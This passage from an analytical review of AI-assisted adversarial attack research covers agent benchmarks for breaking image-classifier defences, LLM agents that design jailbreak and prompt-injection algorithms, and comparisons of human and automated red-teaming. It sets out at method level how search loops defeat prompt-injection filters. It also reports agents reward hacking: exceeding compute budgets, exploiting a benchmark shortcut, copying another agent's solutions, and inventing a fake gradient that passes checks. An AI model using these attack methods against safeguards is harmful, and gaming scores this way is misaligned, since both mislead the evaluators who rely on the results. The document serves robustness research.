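| Run the model | 31 | 20 | Complicated image processing in plain Python that the agent could not convert |
| Make it differentiable | 22 | 9 | A component with no obvious differentiable version |
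| Take one step | 13 | 9 | A gradient that exists but points in a useless direction |
| Take many steps | 11 | 2 | Misleading gradients that the agent never managed to repair |

Carlini and colleagues warn that success at the intermediate tasks, unlike the final score, is partly subjective because nobody can say exactly when a gradient becomes "useful".

In 20 of the 40 failures, the agent never began an attack, usually because it couldn't get somebody else's code into a usable form. In most of the other 20, a successful attack required understanding why a gradient was missing or misleading. Some of the early failures also came from misunderstanding the defence. With some randomised defences, the agent wrote a correct function but rejected it because its outputs didn't exactly match the original's, not realising that a randomised program can give different outputs each time it runs.

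Better engineering alone would not have solved the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 31 defences it could run, or 35%. At that rate, it would have broken about 18 if it had been able to run all 51, though the 20 it couldn't run may be harder or easier to attack.

The step counts suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's advantage was in engineering. GPT-4o ran 12 of the defences and broke 5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran 15 and broke 6. Both broke a slightly larger share of what they ran than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. However, the preprint's results for individual defences list an accuracy under Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack for more than 20 real defences, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 15. The two tables must use different criteria or different runs.

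OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before acting, did worse. o1 succeeded at a single attack step on nine defences but at a full attack on only three, although this last task is usually the easiest. Carlini and colleagues point to earlier work in which reasoning models needed a different kind of agent framework, so the result may reflect a poor match between model and framework more than a lack of ability.

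### One break and one failed attack

Carlini has published the agents' logs on a web page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, and the preprint gives each agent's result on each defence. One of the successful attacks was against k-winners-take-all, a defence that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken.

This defence requires little engineering because it replaces one ordinary component of a network with another, and standard libraries compute a gradient through it automatically. The difficult part is handling its loss, which changes abruptly. Four of the six agents still broke the defence. Accuracy fell from 85.0% on unaltered images to 2.0% under Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack, 8.1% under Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 9.5% under o1's and 10.0% under GPT-4o's.

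Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained version of the defence, but the benchmark may use a version without that training, which should be easier to break. These results therefore don't show that the agents understood the problem as Tramèr and colleagues did.

A fifth agent did much worse on the same code. It paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with o3-mini, which read Claude's work after every five actions and gave advice. This agent reduced accuracy only to 58.4%, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the adviser reduced it to 2.0%. A tester who had run only the advised agent would have reported that the model under attack was fairly robust. The advice also lowered the success rate across the whole benchmark, which surprised Carlini and colleagues.

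The clearest failure of insight came when Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked a defence that contained an operation with no gradient. It wrapped the whole operation in a block of code and invented a gradient for it that returned the sum of the input pixels. The program ran without an error and the gradient was not zero, so the code would have passed a superficial check.

A useful substitute has to behave roughly like the operation it replaces, as Athalye and colleagues' smooth approximation of thermometer encoding did. The sum of the pixels is unrelated to the defence and contains no information about which pixels matter or which class the model will choose. An attack that follows it might do little more than brighten or darken the image. The single FGSM step revealed the mistake, because the altered images did not fool the model. The agent had treated the missing gradient as a programming error to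 suppress, and its workflow included no guidance on what a better substitute would be.

Some attacks had no visible effect. On a randomised defence that cleans images with a generative model before classifying them, GPT-4o's altered images raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%. This difference of 15 images in 1,000 is probably noise, but a careful human tester would see the increase as a sign that the attack was broken.

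### What the ensemble figure means for one user

A defence normally counts as broken by an ensemble of agents if any member breaks it. The ICML abstract doesn't define "ensemble", but the preprint contains a similar count. Its agents together broke 14 different real defences (27%), while the best single agent broke 11. A table caption attributes all 14 to the "strongest agent", but the individual results show that this is the combined total. Three of the 14 were broken only by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode switched on.

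Anyone running a single agent should therefore expect a result closer to Claude Opus 4's 30% than to 37%. If the ICML version uses the same 51 implementations, these percentages correspond to about 15 and 19 defences.

A user could obtain the best-of-several result of 37% by paying for every run, because anyone can run the defence on each agent's images and keep the lowest accuracy. In many other benchmarks, a best-of-several figure overstates a system's usefulness, because a user with several answers can't tell which is right. In the preprint, the cost ranged from $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with o1. At the higher price, running six agents on one defence would cost about $22, far less than an expert's time.

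At success rates like those on the benchmark, an agent's failure to break a defence should hardly change a developer's mind about whether the defence is robust. Assume, for illustration, that 80 of 100 new defences can be broken and that agents do as well on them as they did on the benchmark. A single agent would break 30 and leave 70, of which 50 are breakable, so a surviving defence would still have a 71% chance of being weak. An ensemble would break 37 and leave 63, of which 43 are breakable, so the chance would still be 68%.

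### Breaks that the models may have read about

The papers in the benchmark date from 2015 to 2024, and researchers had published attacks on many of the defences before these models were trained, so a model's training data may include an attack on the defence it is asked to break. Carlini and colleagues argue that the task tests whether a model can generalise to new forms of attack rather than recall old ones from the internet. If an attack on a defence has already been published, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model generalised or recalled it.

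Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of one implementation of SABRE, a defence from 2024, from 99.8% to 3.1%. It may have found the fault by debugging, or it may have known from a 2024 paper by Carlini that there was a faulty line to look for. That paper is listed in the *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, a public reading list, and its title includes the finding that fixing one line of code breaks SABRE.

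Still, having a break in print was often not enough. Six of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020 are in the benchmark, and their paper describes each attack in detail. The preprint's agents broke two of them, k-winners-take-all and mixup inference. These are the lowest accuracies that any agent reached on the others:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy under an agent's attack |
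|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting output codes | 89.0% | 62.9% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 49.1% | 36.4% |
| EMPIR (an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision) | 73.9% | 73.7% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | 94.0% | No result |

The models had very probably seen the 2020 paper or discussions of it. Either they did not connect it with the code they were given, or they could not turn it into a working attack.

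Contamination may also explain part of the gap between exercises and research code. The self-study course had been public for about five years, and its clean, short programs would be easier for a model to memorise than a research repository. A better test would include defences published after the model's training data ends and report results on old and new defences separately.

### No published runs with 2026 models

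These results all come from models available in 2025 or earlier. As of October 2026, no run of AutoAdvExBench with a 2026 model appears to have been published, and the latest model on the benchmark's log page is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on agents that develop new attack algorithms, evaluates those algorithms on jailbreaks and prompt injection rather than on AutoAdvExBench.

Current agents would very likely do better, because stronger coding models less often call functions that an old library doesn't have or fail to convert plain Python code. It is less clear whether they are also better at working out why a gradient is misleading. A new run could measure this if it reported the four tasks separately.

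Such a run would also have a contamination problem that the original did not. The benchmark, its results and the logs of successful attacks have been public since 2025, so a model trained on them could have already seen how to break the defences it was attacking. A much higher score on the same 51 implementations would therefore need confirmation on defences that no agent had attacked before.

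## Search experiments: agents that develop new attacks

An agent in AutoAdvExBench attacks one defence and returns images that work against it. In search experiments, the agent instead looks for an attack procedure, which a tester can run again on other images or models. A search program can try hundreds of variants and keep whichever works best, so it doesn't depend on a single strategy. Tramèr and colleagues had thought that experts would always have to develop the attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen of the defences they studied.

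### A search without a language model

Yao and colleagues built such a program, called A³, in 2021, and it contains no language model. They took published attacks apart and sorted the pieces into three groups: attack algorithms with their settings, changes to a copy of the network that make it easier to attack, and loss functions for the attack to follow. The program then looks for a good combination in four steps:

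1. Change the network. The program tries every possible change with one standard attack and keeps the most useful. An image found this way counts as a success only if it also fools the original model.
2. Propose. A statistical model suggests 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss function, and uses each result to choose the next suggestion.
3. Narrow down. All 64 combinations run on 100 images. The best 16 then run on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, which leaves one winner.
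4. Repeat. The program returns to step 2 with the images that the winner failed to break, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

Step 3 needs $64\times100+16\times200+4\times400=11{,}200$ attacked images. Running all 64 combinations on 400 images would need 25,600.

In the main result, the search found 3.0 to 50.8 points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. But the 50.8-point gain came from running eight attacks in sequence, and the usual three gained 38.1 points on the same defence. One of the ten defences is included only because the search had far more time.

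That defence is an adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all, tested at a limit of 4/255. AutoAttack left it with 64.91% accuracy, and the search with its normal time budget left it with 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per image, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The search took about 26 hours, and the final attack then ran for 38 hours. The two results at the normal budget agreed to within 1.4 points, but both were at least 45 points too high, so agreement between two attacks is weak evidence of robustness if both can fail for the same reason.

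Yao and colleagues also compared the search with three attacks that experts had designed by hand and that the program did not have among its parts. For k-winners-take-all, they removed the method that Tramèr and colleagues had used, to see whether the search could find another way:

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Under the search | Under the best hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence that rejects suspicious images (Stutz and colleagues) | 77.64% | 39.54% with three attacks, 26.87% with eight | 31.6% |
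| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained, at 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

On the first defence, the search came much closer to the experts' result than AutoAttack did, and it beat the experts when it could use eight attacks. On the other two defences it was slightly weaker than the experts, but any of these figures would have been enough for a developer to see that the defence doesn't work.

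On five of the best models from RobustBench, the search changed AutoAttack's result by less than 0.1 points. These models use improved forms of adversarial training and have no unusual component for an adaptive attack to bypass. Every attack the search found for them was a variation on one already in AutoAttack. AutoAttack's figures for these models may be nearly right, or the collection may have lacked the parts needed for a stronger attack.

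Yao and colleagues report that their attacks are typically twice as fast as AutoAttack on the 14 defences where the two are about equally strong, but this excludes the time spent searching for the attacks. With that time included, AutoAttack is faster on all 24 defences. A developer who tests many versions of one defence could still save time by searching once and reusing the attack.

The program cannot write new parts. Yao and colleagues expected experts to keep inventing attacks and adding their parts to the collection, while the program took over the trial and error.

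### How the Claudini loop works

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave the search for new attacks to LLM agents, which can write new code as well as choose from existing parts. The attacks try to make a language model produce a particular text, and they need white-box access to the model. The agent writes and revises the algorithm that searches for attack inputs, not the inputs themselves. The score is a loss that falls as the target model gives the chosen text a higher probability.

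The agent starts with working code for 33 earlier methods and their scores. Each round has four steps:

1. Read the earlier methods and their results.
2. Design a variant and write it as a program.
3. Run the variant on a few training targets with a fixed amount of computing.
4. Read the score and decide what to try next.

The researchers then run the finished methods on held-out targets. In most experiments the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, run in the coding tool Claude Code. Panfilov and colleagues describe the loop as running without a human, but people could intervene if an agent got stuck or began reward hacking, and they switched to another target model when progress stalled.

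Held-out targets matter more here than in the search for image attacks. Even if A³ fits an attack closely to 1,000 test images, every altered image that fools the classifier is a real adversarial example, so the measured accuracy is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy for those images. Panfilov and colleagues claim more broadly that one algorithm is better than another, and an algorithm can look better on five training targets only because an agent has adjusted it to them a hundred times.

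In a separate run against a safety classifier, the agent's variants also beat every earlier method on held-out queries, but the researchers used results on those same queries to choose which variants to report.

### Results on random targets

In the main experiment, each target was a sequence of ten random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A random sequence has no meaning that a method could exploit, so Panfilov and colleagues expected success to depend on the quality of the search algorithm. The agent ran 100 experiments on three small open-weight models: 19 on Qwen-2.5-7B, 44 on Llama-2-7B and 37 on Gemma-7B.

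For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues tuned the 25 best earlier methods with Optuna, a standard program that adjusts a method's settings without changing its algorithm. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B, or 2,500 trials in all. The agent beat the best tuned method by its sixth experiment, and by version 82 its loss was ten times lower.

The tenfold lead shrinks when the methods run on more models. The March 2026 version of the preprint lists the average loss on held-out targets for five models, including two that the agent had never worked on (lower is better):

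| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B (new) | Llama-3-8B (new) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, default settings | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Best earlier method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

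Each row shows one method's results on all five models, and the table includes only the earlier methods with the best averages. Version 82's loss is about an eighth of the tuned method's on Qwen-2.5-7B, but its average loss is only about a quarter lower. On Llama-2-7B, both agent versions did worse than the earlier methods did with default settings, although the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. Losses varied a lot between targets, so the worse results on Llama-2-7B may be partly due to chance. An older method that isn't in the table reached a loss of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, lower than either agent version.

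The agent and Optuna each had an advantage in this comparison. The agent developed its methods on three models, while Optuna tuned on one, which helps the agent on the other two. But Optuna had 25 times as many trials. Panfilov and colleagues also removed most jailbreak-specific features, such as a judge that scores the model's answers, from nine of the 33 earlier methods. They warn that a method that did poorly here may still work well for its original purpose.

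### Prompt injection and the baseline that moved

To test whether a low loss on random tokens carries over to real attacks, Panfilov and colleagues ran the same algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model adversarially trained against prompt injection. The attack had to make the model give a fixed one-word answer on 50 held-out tasks, so a program could check success without a language model as judge. Version 82 succeeded on all 50 tasks, compared with 41 for the best tuned baseline.

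Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap. The agent's method succeeded on all nine tasks where the baseline failed, which gives $p\approx0.004$ in an exact paired test. Its 100% success rate, from 50 successes in 50 tries, is compatible with a true rate as low as 93%.

The agent had not developed these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B or on prompt injection. However, they searched for new inputs on the 70B model itself, using its weights, rather than reusing inputs from smaller models. According to the March version, the researchers ran that model in a compressed form and entered the attacks as token IDs. Some of these token sequences might change when converted to text and back, so an attacker who can only type text into a web page could succeed less than 100% of the time.

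The best baseline's result was 56% in the March version of the preprint and 82% in the later version. The agent's result was 100% in both, so its lead fell from 44 points to 18. Panfilov and colleagues now say the 82% came from a method tuned with Optuna. Better settings, a different amount of computing or both could explain the 26-point increase.

The random-target table has the same problem on a smaller scale. The agent's best average loss is 1.38 lower than that of earlier methods with default settings, but only 0.66 lower than that of tuned methods, so tuning removes just over half of the apparent advantage. Tuning can also change which human-made methods look best. GCG, the 2023 method that many of the others extend, has an average loss of 4.43 with default settings and 3.26 when tuned, almost equal to the 3.23 of its best untuned successor.

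A method's default settings often suit the task it was written for and perform badly on others. Researchers tune a new algorithm repeatedly on the task at hand, so comparing it with untuned baselines measures the effect of the extra tuning as well as the new idea. In the March version, Panfilov and colleagues themselves urged researchers who propose new attacks to tune their baselines as thoroughly as their own methods.

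The two versions also credit different algorithms. The March version credited version 63, which had narrowly missed a shortlist based on training loss but did especially well on Meta-SecAlign. The current preprint credits version 82, which was on that shortlist. Version 82 is the safer choice, because picking a method after seeing its test result favours methods that scored well by chance.

### What a library of earlier attacks contributes

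Panfilov and colleagues also measured how much the agent depends on the literature, an experiment that directly connects literature synthesis with robustness testing. They ran the loop on Qwen-2.5-7B with all 33 earlier methods available, and again with only GCG. The best training losses were:

| Agent | With 33 earlier methods | With GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

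The library reduced the loss by a factor of about 18 for Opus 4.6 and about 6 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 with the library did better than Opus 4.6 without it, so in this experiment access to earlier work mattered more than the choice between two leading models. Without the library, even Opus 4.6 had a higher loss than the 1.41 Optuna reached by tuning an old method.

In the GCG-only condition, both agents could still reach the literature through the internet. Opus 4.6 found a published method online and downloaded a small extra model to run it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG. Nobody had told either agent to look for papers, so the experiment measures how much a ready-made library helps compared with whatever an agent thinks to look up. A direct instruction to search might have narrowed the gap.

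Panfilov and colleagues did not limit how much an agent could read and write between experiments, and the amount of work differed between the two conditions. GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens with the library and 154 million without it, and spent about 19 minutes on each experiment compared with 4.5. Some of the library's benefit may therefore come from the extra work it prompted. The reported results are also training losses, which can overstate progress, although the gaps are too large for overfitting to be likely to explain them all.

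A library of working code also gives an agent much more than a list of papers would. People had already selected the 33 methods, implemented them and measured each one on the same task. An agent that begins with a literature search has to do all this itself, and if it missed a paper or implemented a method incorrectly, it would be closer to the GCG-only condition.

### New combinations, few new ideas

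Panfilov and colleagues traced the origin of each successful variant and found that most of the progress came from combining pieces of earlier attacks and tuning the settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways for a search to escape when it gets stuck. The two best agents, built on Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same central idea. The researchers suspect that this idea is a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though a better one may exist.

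This is close to what A³ did, except that a more flexible program does the combining. Panfilov and colleagues partly blame the design of their loop, in which the smallest experiment is a complete attack run. A human researcher would stop halfway, look at what had gone wrong and test a smaller idea. The team sees the current results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. That is reasonable for the attacks, since a better agent could always add to them, but it doesn't show that a different loop would produce new ideas.

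They also describe the loop as an automated adaptive attack, and argue that any new defence should at least withstand it. In the prompt-injection experiment, however, the agent developed version 82 on unrelated models and never studied Meta-SecAlign's defence. The result shows that a strong general attack was enough, so it is not an example of adaptation in the usual sense. Tramèr and colleagues' claim was about diagnosing a particular defence. The k-winners-take-all results from A³ are better evidence for that claim because the search worked on the defence itself.

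The proposal is still sensible as a minimum requirement, but a defence that passes may be weak. The loop can only improve attacks where it has a numerical score to optimise, and the GCG-only runs show that its attacks can be weak when the library is poor.

### Reward hacking, and which tests exposed it

Panfilov and colleagues report several cases of reward hacking by their agents. Some variants started from the best results of earlier runs, so they used more total compute than the fixed budget allowed. Others adjusted the random starting point until it suited the training targets. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the random-target benchmark, and one agent read solutions that another had produced.

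Whether a held-out test catches such behaviour depends on what the test changes:

| Behaviour | Do new targets of the same kind expose it? | What else can? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from saved results | Yes, because no saved result exists for a new target | A record of all the computing used |
| Choosing a lucky starting point | Yes, because the luck doesn't carry over | Several random starts |
| Using a shortcut in the benchmark | No, because the new targets allow the same shortcut | A different task |
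| Copying another agent's solution | No, because a good copy works as well as the original | Separate files and access logs |

The most instructive case is GPT-5.5's shortcut, which exploited the fact that the benchmark allowed inputs longer than the target text and did not improve the search itself. The shortcut worked equally well on the held-out targets, where its loss of 0.04 was the best in the comparison. On Meta-SecAlign, the same method did worse than the tuned baseline, so testing only on new random sequences would have made it look like the best method.

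Whether the shortcut counts as cheating is debatable. The agent's task was to make a model produce a given text, and it did. The researchers wanted an algorithm that would also work elsewhere, but the score did not measure that. The agent that read another's solutions raises a separate problem. The method it copied may be good, but the score no longer measures what the agent can do without help.

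Held-out targets also exposed ordinary overfitting, including by the tuning program Optuna, which had no means of cheating. As Optuna continued tuning, the training loss kept falling, but the loss on new targets stopped improving.

### Fixing the hypothesis before the attack

An attack's success also doesn't show why it worked, and an agent asked afterwards can easily invent a reason. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a search loop with several precautions against such invented reasons. The loop targets coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can change files and run commands.

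One agent writes a hypothesis explaining why it expects a weakness to exist, and states what evidence would disprove it, before another agent writes the attack. After the attack runs, a third agent compares the record of the run with the hypothesis and labels the result confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. An attack that succeeds for a reason other than the predicted one does not confirm the hypothesis.

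A hypothesis enters the final collection only after at least three confirmations, including one successful attack. If $c$ of $n$ conclusive tests confirmed it, it must also satisfy

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}\ge 0.6$$

Three confirmations in four tests are enough, since $4/6\approx0.67$, but three in five are not, since $4/7\approx0.57$. The filter is fairly loose, because a hypothesis that a test would confirm half the time by luck has a 31% chance of passing within its first four tests. The collection therefore still needs an independent check.

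For that check, Mao and colleagues set aside test cases that the agents never saw during the search. They froze the collection and allowed one attack per held-out case, with no retries or feedback. This is a stricter test than the search, in which an agent can learn from each failure.

Every ten rounds, a critic agent with none of the previous conversation in its context also reviews the collection. It looks for reward hacking, poor hypotheses and kinds of weakness that the search has explored too little. When Mao and colleagues removed the critic, the ASR during the search fell only from 74.00% to 72.46%, but the ASR on held-out cases fell by 17.78 points. The search results alone would therefore have understated the critic's value. The experiment doesn't show which of the critic's jobs made the difference.

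The study also includes a very simple baseline, the attacks that came with each benchmark. On DTap, one of its three benchmarks, these did about as well as the discovered ones:

| Agent under attack | Benchmark's own attacks | Discovered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 48.64% | 47.62% |
| Codex | 37.07% | 36.73% |

Each figure is an average over three language models and 98 held-out cases, so the differences are three successes and one success out of 294 attempts. The benchmark's own attacks were each written for a specific case, whereas the agents had to apply a general idea to cases they had never seen, so matching those attacks is a respectable result. But on this benchmark, the search did not give testers a higher success rate than the attacks they already had.

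The overall lead also depends on the baseline. Mao and colleagues report a mean held-out ASR of 47.0% across all three benchmarks, which is 14.2 points above the strongest rival search method (32.8%) and 10.0 points above the benchmarks' own attacks (37.0%).

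## Comparisons with human experts

The search experiments mostly compared agents with older algorithms or ready-made attacks. Comparing agents with people is harder because people differ a lot in skill and nobody can say how many program queries equal an hour of an expert's time. A 2023 case avoids this problem because an expert and a language model worked on an attack together.

### AI-Guardian: an expert with GPT-4 as programmer

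AI-Guardian is a defence for image classifiers published at IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference. It covers part of each image with a secret pattern and shuffles the class labels in a secret order. Its designers claimed 98% robustness. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, reduced this to 8% with attack code that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote. The 8% seems to be the share of images on which the attack failed to produce one particular wrong label. The defended classifier's accuracy under attack was 0%.

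The attack recovered the secrets by querying the defended model and then used ordinary gradient methods. The work was divided as follows:

| Step | Carlini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Saw from the paper's own results that the defence would fail | No part |
| Set the threat model | Chose which of the paper's claims to test | Wrote the description |
| Rebuild the defence | Described it in a short list | Wrote the code |
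| Plan the attack | Split it into three stages and found their order by trial and error | Coded every idea, good or bad |
| Fix errors | Found them and corrected simple ones by hand | Rewrote code when told what was wrong |
| Choose the final version | Kept the attack that worked best | No part |

The first step depended on warning signs from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist that Carlini had co-written. AI-Guardian's paper claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel value by up to 2.0. Pixel values in these images run from 0 to 1, so such an attack can replace the picture with any other, and the low success rate meant that the attacks were faulty. A program could check for this sign. Another sign was that the defence depended entirely on a secret, yet its designers had not tried to extract it by querying the model. A reviewer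 has to understand why the defence is supposed to work to notice this.

GPT-4 also didn't object to bad plans. At one point Carlini asked it to recover the secret pattern, not realising that he first needed to work out the shuffled labels. The code ran correctly, but the attack failed. A tester who checked only the code might have concluded that the secret was safe.

Carlini was sure he could have written the attack faster himself, even though GPT-4 answered each prompt in under a minute. Later agents worked without his guidance, and the first one that Carlini and colleagues reported in AutoAdvExBench broke 13% of the real defences.

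### Twelve defences, automated attacks and a contest

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three change the prompt, three retrain the model on known attacks, four filter the model's inputs or outputs, and two rely on a test meant to stay hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

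The automated attacks all repeat a loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and updating the method. One version follows gradients, and another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The third is a search in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand, so expert judgement contributed to the automated results too.

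Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, two of the retrained models. MetaSecAlign, the third, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while injected text tries to divert it. The search reached 96%. For seven other defences, the same benchmark allows a comparison between its standard attack and the search:

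| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: standard attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
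| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so testing a useless defence with this model and attack would have produced a perfect result. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, offering $14,600 in ranked prizes and $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The participants and the search faced 29 of the same scenarios. At least one participant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario. The other nine would have looked safe to a tester who used only the search. Several of them probably involved GPT-5 Mini, on which the search did worst overall.

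However, the 100% is a collective result. If 20 people each had an independent 20% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. The search had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think it would do significantly better with several. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. That difference is too small to show that a good individual is better than the search.

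The two sides also had different information. Contestants did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, while the search received the filters' confidence scores. Contestants also had a reason to keep their attacks short and could choose how much effort to spend on each scenario.

The contest's success rates per submission are especially hard to interpret because they depend on who took part as well as on the target. The rate was 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter added, although a filter that only blocks suspicious text shouldn't help an attacker. Participants may have practised on the undefended version, or more skilled people may have attempted the defended one.

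### Platform data and larger contests

*The Attacker Moves Second* is one of several studies in which people and automated systems faced the same targets. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a platform where people attack language models in security puzzles. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who typed everything by hand. The automation consisted of scripts that users ran, so the study doesn't show how people compare with autonomous agents.

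*AIRTBench* (2025) compares AI models with people on challenges that also appear in the Crucible data. Only 6% of people solved the turtle challenge, but three of the eleven models did. On puppeteer1, the success rates were 80% for people and 85% for AI. None of the models solved extractor2, which 22% of people solved.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large human data set on prompt injection, from a contest with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user. *GPT-Red* (2026) uses these data to evaluate an attacking model that OpenAI trained against defending models. The Decoder reports success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people.

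*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian et al., 2026) tests a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Seven hired experts attacked the defence, as did two automated attackers, one based on reinforcement learning and one on an LLM agent.

| Study | Shared targets | People | Automation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 29 scenarios | Usually fewer than 500 per scenario; $14,600 in ranked prizes | One run of up to 800 queries per scenario | People together 100%, best individual 75%; search 69% |
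| Mulla and colleagues | 30 challenges | 8.0 attempts per session; median solution in 1.5 minutes | 472.5 attempts per session; median solution in 11.6 minutes | Manual 47.6%; with scripts 69.5% |
| *AIRTBench*, turtle challenge | 1 challenge | Open platform, with no fixed effort | Usually 10 runs per model; 0.3 to 18.4 minutes to solve | 6% of people; three models |
| *GPT-Red*, with data from Dziemian and colleagues | Held-out contest scenarios | 271,588 attempts in the whole contest; $40,000 in prizes | Training on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs | People 13%; GPT-Red 84% |
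| Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo banking tasks | Seven experts, 144 hours, about $20,000 | Two adaptive attackers | Pooled: 31.0% on GPT-5.4 mini, 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 |

A preference for automating easy challenges does not explain the Crucible result, because weighting the manual success rate on each challenge by the number of users who automated it still gives about 48%. Differences between users are a more likely explanation, since people who can write a script may also be more skilled and more persistent. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1%, while those who only used automation solved 76.9%. Some of the mixed group may have turned to a script after failing by hand, which would make the mixed approach look worse than it is.

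The researchers also had to guess which sessions were automated. Their first rule counted more than 1,000 requests as automated and ten or fewer as manual, so the labels themselves create part of the large gap in attempts. They say manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, although their medians differ by a factor of 7.7. They add that people have no reason to write scripts for quick puzzles, which makes manual work look fast.

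*AIRTBench* may overstate how much faster agents are than people. It claims that agents solve in minutes what takes people days or weeks. For the challenge "fragile", it lists 195 hours for people and 0.7 to 2.6 minutes for the three models that solved it. But Mulla and colleagues measure human solution times on the platform from the first submission to the successful one, including any breaks. They also report that users who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it. If *AIRTBench* measures human time the same way, most of the 195 hours was probably spent on other things.

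The 13% for people in the GPT-Red comparison probably describes a typical attack, since *GPT-Red* calls its measure an average ASR. It can't be the share of scenarios that anyone managed to break on any model, because the contest produced successful attacks in all 41. The 100% in the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, counts the best of hundreds of people. The average also depends on the denominator. The contest's 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attacks that participants submitted for judging. *GPT-Red* notes in a footnote that its result doesn't make the system universally better than human testers.

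Success rates from different contests are also hard to compare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports rates near 100% across models, whereas Dziemian and colleagues report 0.5% to 8.5%. The two studies used different models and scenarios, and may also count attempts differently.

### What expert review found that execution did not

In all these contests, a rule or judge decides whether an attack worked, but much of an expert's job is choosing what to test and deciding what a result means. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied these tasks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

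The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Both require choosing experiments and interpreting failures, though neither concerns adversarial attacks. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate compute credits.

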